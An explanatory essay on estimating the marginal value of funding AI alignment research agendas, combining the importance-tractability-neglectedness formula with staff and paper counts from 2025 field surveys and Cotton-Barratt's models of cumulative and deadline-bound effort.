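# Turning Counts of Research Effort into Marginal-Value Estimates for Alignment Agendas

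## What a marginal-value estimate is and how effort counts enter it

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. Researchers pursue it along many separate lines, called agendas, some of which have far more people than others. Funders often treat a small headcount as a reason to fund an agenda. A marginal-value estimate quantifies that reason as the expected good that one more researcher or dollar would do, given the effort already there.

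Suppose a funder can pay for one more research team and is choosing between two agendas, one with 150 people working on it and one with five. The marginal value of funding the team is the difference between the world with it and the world without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the team would raise the large agenda's total progress from 300 units to 303 and the small agenda's from 5 to 9. The small agenda would then be the better buy, even though the large one has produced twice as much per person (2 units against 1). The per-person figure is an average over people whom somebody else already pays, so it doesn't measure what a new team would add. A small agenda isn't always the better choice, though, because it may have only five people after many others looked at it and saw nothing to do.

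Marginal value is usually lower than average value because people take the easiest opportunities first. In the talk *Prospecting for Gold*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2016) compared this to a goldfield where the first arrivals pick nuggets off the ground and later ones need heavy machinery. *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives figures for vaccination. Wider vaccination in sub-Saharan Africa in the 2000s would have saved a life for about $300 in 2025 dollars. Large funders have since taken most of those opportunities, and the cheapest life-saving programmes now cost around $3,000 per life saved. A donor who relied on vaccination's average record would overestimate how much good another donation would do.

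Cotton-Barratt also separates two meanings of "high priority". It can mean that the world should spend a lot on an area in total, or that the next bit of spending there would do a lot of good. So the funder can believe that the large agenda deserves its 150 people, and will always deserve more people than the small one, and still put the next team on the small one.

### The three-factor product

It is hard to guess outright what one more researcher would achieve. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* therefore splits the question into three parts and multiplies the answers:

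good done per extra person = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ proportional increase in effort) × (proportional increase in effort ÷ extra person)

"Share of problem solved" is the denominator of the first term and the numerator of the second, so it cancels. "Proportional increase in effort" cancels in the same way between the second and third terms. This leaves good done per extra person, which is the marginal value.

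Each term has a name. Importance (I), which 80,000 Hours calls scale, is the good done if the problem were fully solved. Tractability (T), or solvability, is the share of the problem that people would expect to solve by doubling the effort on it. The share is an expected value, so a 10% chance of solving everything counts the same as a sure 10%. Neglectedness is the proportional increase that one more unit of effort brings. With R people already at work, one more person is an increase of 1/R. The product is then

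marginal value = I × T ÷ R

and the headcount enters as R. It should enter only there, though in practice it tends to leak into people's judgements of T as well.

Here is the calculation for the funder's two agendas, with invented inputs and with importance and tractability set equal on purpose:

| | Small agenda | Large agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Importance (I) | 1,000 units | 1,000 units |
| Tractability (T) | 10% per doubling | 10% per doubling |
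| Current effort (R) | 5 people | 150 people |
| Increase from one more person (1/R) | 20% | 0.67% |
| Share solved by that person (T ÷ R) | 2% | 0.067% |
| Marginal value | 20 units | 0.67 units |

One more person is worth 30 times as much on the small agenda because the large one has 30 times as many people (150 versus 5). Anyone who argues from headcount alone is assuming the equal values in the first two rows of this table. If the large agenda's problem were ten times as important, and a doubling of effort would solve 40% of it, one more person there would be worth 10,000 × 0.4 ÷ 150, or about 27 units, which would reverse the ranking. An additional person is worth more on the large agenda once its I × T is more than 30 times the small agenda's.

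The table simplifies by scaling a doubling down to a single hire in proportion, so that a 20% increase in staff brings a fifth of the progress a 100% increase would. With diminishing returns, the first person added in a doubling contributes more than the last, so the true figure for one hire is somewhat higher. If every doubling brings equal progress, the correction for a very small addition is a factor of about 1.44 on every agenda, so the ranking doesn't change. A team of five joining a group of five doubles the effort, so the funder can read directly from T that the team should solve 10% of the problem.

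Cotton-Barratt concedes that factoring the estimate into three terms that cancel is mathematically trivial, but defends it because the pieces are easier to interpret and measure than the whole. That seems right for research, up to a point. A person who could say directly how much of a problem another $1 million would solve would not need R. Few people can say that about an alignment agenda, but many would guess what twice the staff could do. R is also the only one of the three terms that anyone can count, which probably explains why these arguments rely so heavily on headcounts.

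### Where the framework came from

The importance, tractability and neglectedness (ITN) framework was used informally before it was written as a formula. *ITN framework*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, credits the informal version to Holden Karnofsky, who developed it around 2013 at the charity evaluator GiveWell. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources.) In a May 2013 post, GiveWell (2013) announced a search for causes where philanthropic funding was unusually low relative to the importance and tractability of the problems. It loosely defined a cause as a set of problems where the people working on them are likely to interact and evaluating them takes overlapping knowledge. The post did not express the three criteria as quantities to be multiplied.

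A year later, Karnofsky's *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas* set out importance, tractability and "crowdedness" as criteria for choosing policy causes. Karnofsky acknowledged that these judgements were coarse, and thought the team could distinguish enormously important, reasonably important and relatively unimportant areas only with limited confidence. The criteria also overlapped. Gaps in existing work give a newcomer more reason to expect progress, so a judgement of tractability already includes some crowdedness.

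In December 2014, Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, derived a similar product in a different way, by asking what an extra dollar achieves on a problem of unknown difficulty. Let z be the money spent on the problem so far, and assume that one more dollar raises the chance of a solution this year by k/z, where k is a constant. If having the solution a year sooner is worth B, the extra dollar is worth kB/z. B corresponds to importance, 1/z to neglectedness and k to tractability. Cotton-Barratt had not set out to reproduce the three-factor model and took the match as some evidence that the model is robust.

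The same essay has a worked estimate for nuclear fusion, using a variant of the formula that replaces z with current annual spending. The inputs are spending of $5 billion a year, a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, and an even chance of success by the time the world has spent 100 times as much as it has so far. Tractability is then 0.5 divided by 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100. The result is 1,000 × 0.5 ÷ (5 × 4.6), or about $22 of benefit per dollar. Cotton-Barratt offered this as a rough first pass, good enough to suggest that a more careful calculation might be worth doing.

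The wiki entry traces the formal definitions at 80,000 Hours to this late-2014 work. The definitions match only loosely, since the 2014 essay uses kB/z and the version with cancelling units is in the 2016 talk. 80,000 Hours scored solvability qualitatively until a rewrite announced in February 2017, in *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*. The rewrite defined solvability as the share of a problem that doubling the resources would solve.

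Karnofsky's project became Open Philanthropy and is now the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, which still uses the three criteria informally. Coefficient Giving reports in *Strategic Cause Selection* that over the past decade it has come to put significantly more weight on importance and somewhat less on tractability, because tractability is hard to judge over the medium term.

### Scores instead of products

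Whole causes differ so much that the raw numbers become unwieldy. 80,000 Hours gives the example of global health, which receives about $300 billion a year, against under $100 million for efforts to tackle factory farming. Its answer is a logarithmic scale on which two points mean a factor of ten. Adding scores then does the work of multiplying factors. For neglectedness the scale runs from 12 down to 0, and its upper rows are these:

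| Neglectedness score | Full-time staff | Direct annual spending |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 or fewer | $100,000 or less |
| 10 | 10 | $1 million |
| 8 | 100 | $10 million |
| 6 | 1,000 | $100 million |
| 4 | 10,000 | $1 billion |

If a problem's staff and money fall in different rows, it gets the lower score, because that is where most of the resources are. A problem with 100 staff and $100 million a year scores 6. For solvability, a problem scores 8 if doubling the effort would solve all of it, 6 if that would solve 10%, and 4 if that would solve 1%. For scale, a problem scores 16 if solving it would cut the risk of human extinction by 10%, and 12 if solving it would cut that risk by 0.1%.

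Adding the scores is the same calculation as multiplying the underlying quantities. For example, a problem might be worth 0.1% of extinction risk (12 points), with ten people working on it (10 points) and a doubling of effort expected to solve 10% of it (6 points), for a total of 28. According to 80,000 Hours' conversion table, one extra person on a problem scoring 28 reduces existential risk by 0.001%. Multiplying the quantities directly also gives 0.001% (0.1% × 10% × 1/10). 80,000 Hours advises against putting weight on such absolute figures and prefers to compare problems by their totals.

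As a rule of thumb, 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident that one problem is better to work on than another if its total is at least 4 points higher, a factor of at least 100. A gap of 3 points or less looks more like a close call.

For the funder, interpolating between the table's rows gives a score of about 10.6 for 5 people and about 7.6 for 150, a gap of just under 3 points. By the rule of 80,000 Hours, which popularised the method, a thirtyfold difference in headcount is therefore still a close call if everything else is equal. The gap may be even smaller, because 80,000 Hours assumes that any problem receives at least $1 million a year unless a comprehensive search has shown otherwise. That assumption caps the small agenda's score at 10 and cuts its advantage from 30 times to 15.

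The rule may be too strict for this use. 80,000 Hours framed it for comparing problems as different as malaria and nuclear war, where all three factors are uncertain. If two agendas serve the same goal, an error in valuing that goal affects both equally and doesn't change the comparison, so a 3-point gap between agendas could mean more than a 3-point gap between causes. How much more depends on how well anyone can compare the agendas' tractability, which 80,000 Hours says is typically the hardest factor to score.

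### Agendas that share a goal

An alignment agenda is a line of research with its own aim and methods. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025) lists value learning, which means teaching models objectives that fit human values, for instance by training them on human feedback. Another agenda, scalable oversight, deals with keeping a system aligned when people cannot practically check its work directly. The website of the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey of the field, has an entry on a third agenda, pragmatic interpretability. Researchers in this area work on specific safety problems, such as detecting hidden goals, using lightweight tools to examine or steer a model's internal activity. They do this without first trying to explain the whole model.

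80,000 Hours says that people can also use the three questions within an area, for example to compare research on malaria with research on HIV. Some parts of the comparison are even easier there, because the benefits of both options are measured the same way. But malaria and HIV are separate problems, and curing one would not reduce the other. Alignment agendas overlap much more. The *Shallow Review* website sorts agendas by the underlying problem they could help with, and it lists 24 under the difficulty of specifying human values.

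When agendas overlap like this, the importance of one depends on whether the others succeed. Suppose success in either of the funder's two agendas would achieve their shared goal, and the large one has a 60% chance of achieving it anyway. The small agenda's success then matters only in the other 40% of cases. If the chances are independent, its importance falls from 1,000 units to 400, and the value of one more person falls from 20 units to 8. Agendas can also complement each other, when neither is much use alone and progress on one raises the value of the other. Neither effect matters much when comparing malaria with factory farming.

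An agenda is also an approach to a problem, and that approach may be unable to solve the whole problem. Lizka's *ITN 201: pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, a post on misuses of the framework in back-of-the-envelope calculations, gives alignment as one example. Lizka doubts that any amount of technical alignment research could bring the risk from rogue AI agents down to about zero. This worry is stronger for a single agenda within alignment. If a method could solve at most a fifth of the shared problem even with unlimited staff, the funder should enter 200 units for its importance instead of 1,000, or make an equivalent cut in tractability.

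The estimate also depends on where one agenda stops and the next begins. 80,000 Hours warns that a motivated person can make a problem look more or less pressing by redefining it. Listing agendas differently can have the same effect unintentionally. Suppose the 150-person agenda is listed as ten sub-agendas of 15 people each, all doing the same work as before. If every sub-agenda keeps the full 1,000 units of importance and the same 10% tractability, the value of one more person rises from 0.67 units to 6.7. Lizka recommends first deciding which work to count as effort, then drawing the problem's boundary around it. If the ten sub-agendas are equally valuable, each then gets 100 units of importance for its 15 people, and the value of one more person returns to 0.67 units.

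## Preparing the effort counts

To use I × T ÷ R, a funder needs one figure for the people on each agenda. The most detailed public source is the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*. Its producers, the research group Arb Research, sorted a year of work (December 2024 to November 2025) into 74 agendas and estimated the staff on most of them. They give the estimates in full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is a person working full time or several part-timers adding up to one. Many of the estimates are wide ranges:

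| Agenda | What researchers do | Estimated FTEs | Papers and posts listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic explanations | Formalise explanations of a network's behaviour, to predict which unusual inputs would cause extreme behaviour | 1–10 | 5 |
| Control | Get useful work out of models that may be trying to sabotage it | 5–50 | 22 |
| Guaranteed-safe AI | Build systems whose outputs come with a quantitative guarantee of meeting a formal safety specification | 10–100 | 5 |
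| Sparse coding | Break a model's internal activity into separate, interpretable features | 50–100 | 44 |
| Reverse engineering | Work out which parts of a model perform which computations | 100–200 | 33 |
| Debate | Have AI systems argue against each other, on the theory that true claims are easier to defend | blank | 6 |

The reviewers say they are not specialists in almost any of this. They spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information, so they expect to be "off by some additional unknown factor". They asked 50 researchers to check the draft quickly, but some errors survived. A commenter from AE Studio, a company whose agenda has its own entry, pointed out that the three paper titles listed there did not exist, although the links led to real work under other names. The staff estimates are clearly informed guesses, though the wrong titles don't make the entry's figure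 of 15 FTEs wrong.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) counts by organisation instead. The corrected list has 67 active organisations, with 604 FTEs in technical AI safety (rounded to 600) and about 500 more in non-technical work such as policy. The largest technical entries are the UK's AI Security Institute (50), Anthropic (40) and the evaluation organisation METR (31). To estimate each organisation's FTEs, McAleese looked at its team page, LinkedIn and published output, then made what he calls an intuitive guess.

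People who knew particular organisations thought some of the guesses were too low. One commenter put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40, where the list had 30. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI estimated 18 technical FTEs there, where the list had 10. Another commenter noticed that McAleese had raised the figures for past years since the 2022 edition, and inferred that the current total might be 50–100% too low. That inference is weaker than it looks because, besides adding organisations, McAleese had switched to assuming that each one always had its present staff. This assumption inflates the early figures but is no evidence that the 2025 total is too low.

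### Why the two totals disagree

The reviewers give a staff figure for 63 of their 74 agendas. The lower ends of those figures add up to 1,142 FTEs, using single numbers as given and counting "100+" as 100. The upper ends add up to 2,872, counting the three open-ended entries at their stated minimums. Even the lower total is 1.9 times McAleese's 604, and it leaves out "iterative alignment", the routine training developers use to improve a model's behaviour, which the reviewers put at more than 500 FTEs "in some sense".

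Double counting explains part of the gap. The reviewers allow people and papers to appear under several agendas. For example, "Pragmatic interpretability" and "other interpretability" both have a range of 30–60, and their lists of researchers begin with the same seven names. Adding the two entries together probably counts many people twice. If someone divides their week between three agendas and counts as a full person on each, their contribution to R is on average three times too large.

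The rest of the difference comes from scope. McAleese counts people at organisations that do recognisable AI safety work, so he may miss a university researcher who spends half the week on alignment. The reviewers start from papers and posts, so they include many academics and developers' staff. The published data do not separate the two causes, so the true total could be well above 604 and well below 1,142.

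The gap is largest where the reviewers divided an area most finely. The low ends of their ranges for 14 interpretability agendas add up to 384 FTEs, compared with 122 at the organisations McAleese files under interpretability. For their 12 evaluation agendas, the low ends add up to at least 361, compared with 100. Control is a single entry, and McAleese's 11 FTEs fall within the reviewers' range of 5–50. Dividing an area finely makes it easier to count the same person under several agendas, so the gap looks like double counting, though researchers missing from McAleese's list could also explain part of it.

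A better way to correct the counts is to take the few agendas under serious consideration, list the people on each, and divide each person's time among those agendas. Scaling every agenda's count down by a common factor to match 604 would not change a ranking, because it would multiply every marginal value by the same amount.

### Turning a range into a number

The formula divides by R, so when a funder has only a range for R, the quantity to average is 1/R. The range for guaranteed-safe AI is 10–100. If the true count is equally likely to be 10 or 100, one more person adds either 10% or 1% to the effort, or 5.5% on average, which is what one person adds to a group of about 18. Using the arithmetic midpoint of the range, 55, would give only 1.8%.

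For a range with many possible values in between, a convenient model is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the count follows a bell curve. It suits these estimates because the uncertainty is in multiples: the reviewers might be out by a factor of three in either direction. Reading the range as a 90% interval, with a 5% chance that the truth lies below it and a 5% chance that it lies above, gives three numbers:

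- The median is the geometric midpoint, √(low × high). For 10–100 that is √1,000, or 32.
- The log error σ, which is the standard deviation of the error on the logarithmic scale, is ln(high ÷ low) ÷ 3.29. Here it is 2.303 ÷ 3.29 = 0.70. The divisor is 3.29 because 90% of a bell curve lies within 1.645 standard deviations on either side of the middle.
- The count that gives the right average of 1/R is the median × e^(−σ²/2). Here it is 31.6 × 0.78, or about 25.

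The table below shows the results of the same steps for the other agendas. Only the ranges come from Arb Research. The other columns are calculated from those ranges using the 90% assumption.

| Agenda | Range | Arithmetic midpoint | Median | σ | Count to divide by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic explanations | 1–10 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 0.70 | 2.5 |
| Control | 5–50 | 27.5 | 16 | 0.70 | 12 |
| Guaranteed-safe AI | 10–100 | 55 | 32 | 0.70 | 25 |
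| Sparse coding | 50–100 | 75 | 71 | 0.21 | 69 |
| Reverse engineering | 100–200 | 150 | 141 | 0.21 | 138 |

The last column is the one to use for an expected marginal value. The median and σ are also worth recording, because they describe the estimate and its error separately. The arithmetic midpoint is a poor choice for either purpose. It makes reverse engineering look 2.7 times as crowded as guaranteed-safe AI, whereas the last column makes it 5.6 times as crowded. The choice doesn't affect the comparison between heuristic explanations and guaranteed-safe AI, because both ranges span a factor of ten and the correction cancels.

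The last column is right only if errors in the count are unrelated to errors in I and T, and marginal value is proportional to 1/R. If marginal value falls more slowly as effort grows, the correction is smaller. Arb Research also doesn't say how confident it is in its ranges. If the true count certainly lies between 10 and 100, with every value equally likely on a logarithmic scale, the count to divide by is 26, so the choice of a bell curve matters little. If the range has only an even chance of containing the true count, σ rises to 1.71 and the count to divide by falls to 7, because most of the expected value then comes from the possibility that almost nobody works on the agenda.

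A funder can often rule that possibility out in an afternoon by listing names. For heuristic explanations, the reviewers name five researchers, and McAleese counts four FTEs at the Alignment Research Center, the non-profit where that work is concentrated. Both figures are above the 2.5 in the table. Four is probably the better number, and using it would cut the agenda's estimated marginal value by more than a third.

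### Blanks, open ends and single figures

A blank in the review means the reviewers gave no estimate, not that the count is zero or the agenda is neglected. The review has 11 blanks, including those for debate, agent foundations (the mathematical theory of what agents and goals are) and the two iterative-alignment entries.

McAleese's list can fill some of them. It has eight FTEs at three active organisations working on agent foundations, which is probably an undercount, since independent researchers rarely appear in a list of organisations. For debate, the number of papers gives a rough range. Across the five agendas above, median staff divided by listed outputs runs from 0.6 FTEs per output (heuristic explanations) to 6.3 (guaranteed-safe AI). Debate has six outputs, so it might have between 4 and 38 FTEs. In ratio terms, that is no narrower than the reviewers' own wide ranges, but debate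 would otherwise have no estimate.

Three entries are given only as "100+", so the funder has to choose an upper end and should state it. With an upper end of 300, the count to divide by is about 164. With 1,000, it is about 248. The difference seldom matters much for agendas this crowded.

Other entries are single figures, such as 30 for research on models' values and preferences. These have errors too, even when none are stated. The corrections to McAleese's list suggest how large such errors can be. Correcting DeepMind from 30 to 40 implies a log error of 0.29, and correcting the Center for Human-Compatible AI from 10 to 18 implies one of 0.59. Two cases are very little evidence, and people are more likely to write in about an error than to confirm a correct figure. Still, σ = 0.5 seems a more sensible default than zero.

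### Where one agenda ends and the next begins

As in the earlier example of ten sub-agendas of 15 people, listing one agenda as n equal pieces multiplies its estimated marginal value by n if each piece is assigned the agenda's full importance. If the importance is also divided equally among the pieces, the estimate doesn't change.

Double counting has the opposite effect, making marginal value look too low. Suppose a list divides an agenda of 100 people into two halves, and 30 of the people count towards both. Each half then appears to have 65 people instead of 50, so even if importance is divided correctly, its estimated marginal value is 77% of the correct figure. If all 100 people count towards both halves, and each half keeps the agenda's whole importance, the two mistakes cancel out and the estimate is correct.

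Splitting an agenda is useful when its parts differ. Suppose a tenth of an agenda's people work on a part that accounts for three-tenths of its importance, and tractability is equal throughout. One more person is worth three times the overall average on that part and 0.78 times the average on the rest. A single entry for the whole agenda would hide this difference. The funder should therefore split an agenda when they can defend a separate importance figure for each part, and otherwise keep it whole.

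The counts for sparse coding and reverse engineering may overlap. Researchers in both try to explain how a model works inside, so a funder might reasonably treat them as one agenda. Using the medians, the merged agenda has 141 people if everyone in sparse coding is already in the reverse-engineering count, and 212 if nobody is. The overlap changes R by at most a factor of 1.5. Assigning the full importance of understanding models to each entry would be a bigger error.

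The boundaries between agendas also change between editions. The reviewers split and merged many agendas while preparing the 2025 list, and they describe the taxonomy as specific to that year. If an agenda's count falls from one edition to the next, people may have left, or some of them may only be listed under another heading.

### Papers and dollars as substitutes

Paper counts are easier to reproduce than guesses about staff. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers accepted at ten conferences from 2020 to 2025, and found 2,182 on AI safety. The table gives seven of the study's 19 safety areas, starting with the three largest:

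| Area | Safety papers, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 |
| Red-teaming (attacking models to find weaknesses) | 422 |
| Alignment training | 398 |
| Scalable oversight | 113 |
| Agent foundations | 37 |
| Scheming and deception | 14 |
| Control | 2 |

By paper count, interpretability is about 380 times as crowded as control. By McAleese's headcount, it is 11 times as crowded (122 FTEs against 11). A funder who switched from counting people to counting papers would therefore make control look 34 times more neglected relative to interpretability. Most of that difference is an artefact of how the papers were counted. Arb Research listed 22 outputs on control in a single year because it included preprints and blog posts. Silva's classification also gives each paper only one main area, so a paper about monitoring an untrusted model may be classified under another area.

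Definitions change the totals as well. Silva used a deliberately narrow definition of safety, which excludes general work on reliability and explainability, and found 1,282 safety papers in 2025. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026), a dataset of grants, events and publications, lists 3,813 for the same year, based on a keyword search of preprints with duplicates removed. Its counts for individual research directions need more care because a paper that matches several searches counts towards each one.

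Papers also represent different amounts of work. Finke, in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, compared 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from DeepMind, and called weighting them equally the analysis's biggest fault. Commenters added that the search had missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, and that labs rarely publish their work on improving frontier models. Finke suggests weighting papers by their number of authors, which would help somewhat but wouldn't account for unpublished work. In an effort count, papers are most useful for checking a suspicious headcount or setting a range for a missing one.

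Grant funding and headcounts give very different ratios of effort. *A genealogy of AI safety* records about $1.04 million of itemised grants for interpretability and $96.7 million for evaluations, about 93 times as much. McAleese's headcounts for the two are similar, at 122 and 100. The grant figures leave out Anthropic's spending on its own interpretability team, and the dataset lists venture capital separately, including $50 million for the interpretability company Goodfire. The evaluations total also includes funding for whole government institutes, such as $36.5 million for Canada's. Anyone who used the grant figures as R would conclude that interpretability had very few resources.

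The choice between counting people and counting dollars matters even when both counts are complete, because some agendas cost more per person. If one agenda needs $1 million a year for each researcher, mostly for computing, and another needs $200,000, switching from people to dollars makes the first look five times more crowded relative to the second. The simplest choice is the unit the funder is adding, which is dollars for a grant and FTEs for a decision about where one researcher should work. T must then refer to a doubling of effort measured in that unit.

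### Laboratory staff and indirect effort

McAleese's list has 85 FTEs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) made a rough count of safety staff. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, the count was about 373 people working full time on safety at those three companies and xAI, or 3.4% of a combined workforce of more than 11,000. About 200 of them were at OpenAI, where McAleese lists 15 FTEs. The percentage at least looks plausible, since the reviewers at Arb Research put safety teams below 5% of staff at each of five large developers.

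Replacing McAleese's 85 with Olson's 373 would raise the field's total from 604 to 892, but the two figures may not cover the same jobs. Mentat points out that Olson's category has no stated definition, and developers' safety teams include people who ban abusive accounts or write usage policy as well as alignment researchers. A funder who wants to add the missing staff has to decide how many to count and which agendas they work on. Only those agendas then get a larger R.

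Some people contribute to an agenda without working on it directly. Someone who trains commercial models, for example, may develop a method that alignment researchers later adopt. One way to include such people is to count each as a fraction of a direct researcher. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 people outside an agenda each contribute a tenth as much to it as a direct researcher would, adding 5 to R. An agenda with 5 direct researchers then has an effective count of 10, which halves its marginal value. An agenda with 150 has an effective count of 155, and its marginal value hardly changes. So indirect effort matters most where the direct count is smallest. Work by AI systems raises the same issue, and the reviewers' figures for laboratory staff explicitly exclude it.

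### Counts that have gone out of date

Both headcounts describe 2025, when the field was growing by about a fifth each year. Growth alone would raise every count together, but people also move between agendas. On December 3, 2026, Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team was shifting from fully explaining neural networks to safety work that can produce results within 18 months. McAleese had counted all 40 of Anthropic's researchers under interpretability. They may well still belong there, so the category total could be right while the counts for the agendas within it are wrong.

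Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of them moved from reverse engineering to pragmatic interpretability. By the medians of the reviewers' ranges, reverse engineering would shrink from 141 people to 121, and pragmatic interpretability would grow from 42 to 62. Reverse engineering would then have 1.9 times as many people as pragmatic interpretability, down from 3.3 times. A single team's decision can change the ratio that much because most agendas are small.

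Newer sources can show where such changes are likely. *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Garg, December 2026) collects the projects offered by four training programmes and labels them by research theme. A count of these projects shows where new researchers are being trained rather than how many people already work on each theme, but it could prompt a funder to recheck an old headcount. For the handful of agendas near the top of a ranking, emailing the main teams to ask who works on what, and for how much of the week, would probably improve R more than any further adjustment to the 2025 figures.

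## Counting past, present or expected effort

A headcount measures the rate of effort. An agenda with 20 people gains 20 person-years of work each year, but its progress depends on all the person-years so far, including those of people who have left. Curves of returns to research therefore usually have cumulative effort on the horizontal axis. Dividing by a headcount, as in I × T ÷ R, works only if the yearly figure is a good proxy for the relevant total.

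80,000 Hours has described neglectedness in terms of both present and expected effort. Its framework counts the people or dollars "currently being dedicated" to a problem, whereas its *Why the problem you work on is the biggest driver* considers how much effort others will invest. 80,000 Hours says it has no general way to allow for future effort. It suggests only avoiding extreme neglectedness scores and considering where resources are heading.

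The choice can change a ranking when agendas grow at different rates. Take two invented agendas with equal importance and tractability and 20 people each. The steady agenda has been growing by 21% a year, the rate that McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives for technical safety staff as a whole. The doubling agenda has doubled every year. The steady agenda had 20 people this year, 16.5 last year, 13.7 the year before, and so on back. Cotton-Barratt gives the sum of such a series, where R is this year's effort, f the growth rate and z the effort to date:

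z = R ÷ (1 − 1/(1 + f))

That comes to about 115 person-years for the steady agenda and 40 for the doubling one, so the steady agenda has had nearly three times as much work even though the two have the same headcount.

Effort to date is hard to estimate because few people counted researchers at the time. A commenter who remembered the field in 2015 thought that at most 30 people were working on existential risk from AI. McAleese had estimated about 50 and agreed that this was too high. If the early counts are too high, growth since then has been faster than 21% a year. With 30% growth, the estimate for the steady agenda, which has 20 people, would fall from 115 person-years to date to 87.

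### A funder who pays for everything

In Cotton-Barratt's simplest case, a single funder pays for all the research on a problem. The funder can spend a dollar on research now, or invest it and spend it in a year. Total research by the end of next year is the same either way, so spending now adds only a chance of having the solution a year sooner. The value of that chance is kB/z, the 2014 formula introduced earlier, where z is the money spent so far, B is the benefit of having the solution a year sooner, and k is the problem's tractability.

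The funder should compare this value with i, the real interest the dollar would earn by waiting. Research is worth bringing forward until z reaches kB/i. Cotton-Barratt's example uses 3% interest and k = 1/15, which roughly fits an even chance of success by the time total spending has grown a thousandfold. Total spending should then reach about 2.2 times B, or about $22 million if a solution were worth $10 million a year.

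For a sole funder, then, the denominator is effort to date. One more person-year adds 2.5% to the doubling agenda's 40 person-years and 0.87% to the steady agenda's 115, so it is worth 2.9 times as much on the doubling agenda. This assumes the funder can freely move research from one year to the next, which is easier with money than with a team of specialists.

### One contributor among several

Most alignment funders share an agenda with others. For this case, Cotton-Barratt assumes that the others will spend the same amount whatever the funder does, although real funders respond to one another. Under this assumption, an extra dollar from the funder raises total spending by a full dollar. If everyone together spends R dollars a year, that extra dollar brings the solution forward by 1/R of a year.

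In the fusion estimate from earlier, the world spends $5 billion a year on research, so one more dollar brings fusion power forward by a five-billionth of a year, or about six thousandths of a second. Fusion power might be worth $1,000 billion a year, so getting it that much sooner is worth $200 if it is about to arrive.

The solution may never arrive, though, or it may arrive when yearly spending is much higher and a dollar saves less time. Two more symbols allow for this. The chance of success by the time total spending reaches some larger amount y is p, and y/z is that amount as a multiple of spending so far. Cotton-Barratt assumes that spending grows at a constant rate, and that every doubling of the total between z and y is equally likely to bring the solution. The growth rate then cancels out, because faster growth makes success likelier in any given year but also reduces the time that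 today's dollar will save. What remains is

marginal value ≈ B × p ÷ (R × ln(y/z))

For fusion, p is 0.5 and y/z is 100, which gives the earlier answer of about $22 per dollar.

The answer depends much more on R than on the guess about difficulty. The companion post *Make your own cost-effectiveness Fermi estimates for one-off problems* explains that the $5 billion used for R started as a $1.5 billion figure from a quick search and was then raised to allow for non-financial inputs. The unadjusted figure would have given $72 per dollar. A tenfold increase in y/z, from 100 to 1,000, only lowers the answer from $22 to $14. This helps funders because they can at least research R, while nobody knows y/z.

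The companion post recommends the approximation only for problems that people could plausibly solve in the next decade or two. The approximation also leaves out a factor of 1 − z/y, which is 0.99 for fusion but only 0.5 if y is twice the spending so far. It therefore gives twice the correct value for an agenda that may be one doubling away from success.

An early solution frees someone else's money for other uses, a smaller benefit that the formula also leaves out. If fusion spending grows at the rate of interest and each freed dollar is worth 80 cents to the funder, this would add about 9 cents to the $22. Cotton-Barratt expects the effect to change an estimate by more than a factor of two only rarely, mostly for problems close to a solution.

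With 20 people each, the steady and doubling agendas tie if they have the same p and the same y/z, where an equal y/z means that the remaining difficulty is the same multiple of past effort. If both agendas instead needed a total of 1,000 person-years to reach the same chance of success, the steady one would be closer to that total, and adding one person to it would be worth about 1.4 times as much as adding one to the doubling agenda.

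### Work that must come before a deadline

A late solution is still worth having in both of those cases, but this is doubtful for much alignment research, because a method for controlling a dangerous AI system has little value after the system has done its damage. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) treats this situation separately. If the chance of success rises with the logarithm of total effort (the next section examines that assumption), one more unit of work raises that chance by an amount proportional to 1/x, where x is all the effort that will go into the problem before people need the solution.

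If the deadline for the two agendas is three years away and both keep growing as before, the steady agenda adds 24, 29 and 35 person-years, for a total of 204. The doubling agenda adds 40, 80 and 160, for a total of 320. One more person-year is now worth 1.6 times as much on the steady agenda as on the doubling one.

Cotton-Barratt also considers a deadline case in which work attracts more work, for example because researchers train successors. If a funder raises all the effort so far by 1%, the total stays 1% higher in every later year. One extra person-year now would grow to 8 by the deadline on the doubling agenda, but only to 1.8 on the steady one. These are 2.5% and 0.87% of the final totals, the same shares as in the sole-funder case, so the denominator is again effort to date.

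| What one more person-year changes | Divide by | Steady agenda | Doubling agenda | Worth more on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same funder does it now instead of next year | Effort to date | 115 | 40 | Doubling, 2.9 times |
| It brings forward a solution that others also fund | Current yearly effort | 20 | 20 | Tie, if p and y/z are equal |
| It adds to the total at the deadline and attracts no other work | Expected total by the deadline | 204 | 320 | Steady, 1.6 times |
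| It adds to the total at the deadline and attracts more work in proportion | Effort to date | 115 | 40 | Doubling, 2.9 times |

The funder therefore needs to know why an agenda is growing. If each cohort of researchers trains the next, the funder should credit early work with the later work it causes. If the agenda is growing because a large developer has decided to hire, one more outside researcher probably won't affect the trend, and the expected total is the better denominator. Cotton-Barratt considers the two deadline models opposite extremes and expects the truth to lie between them.

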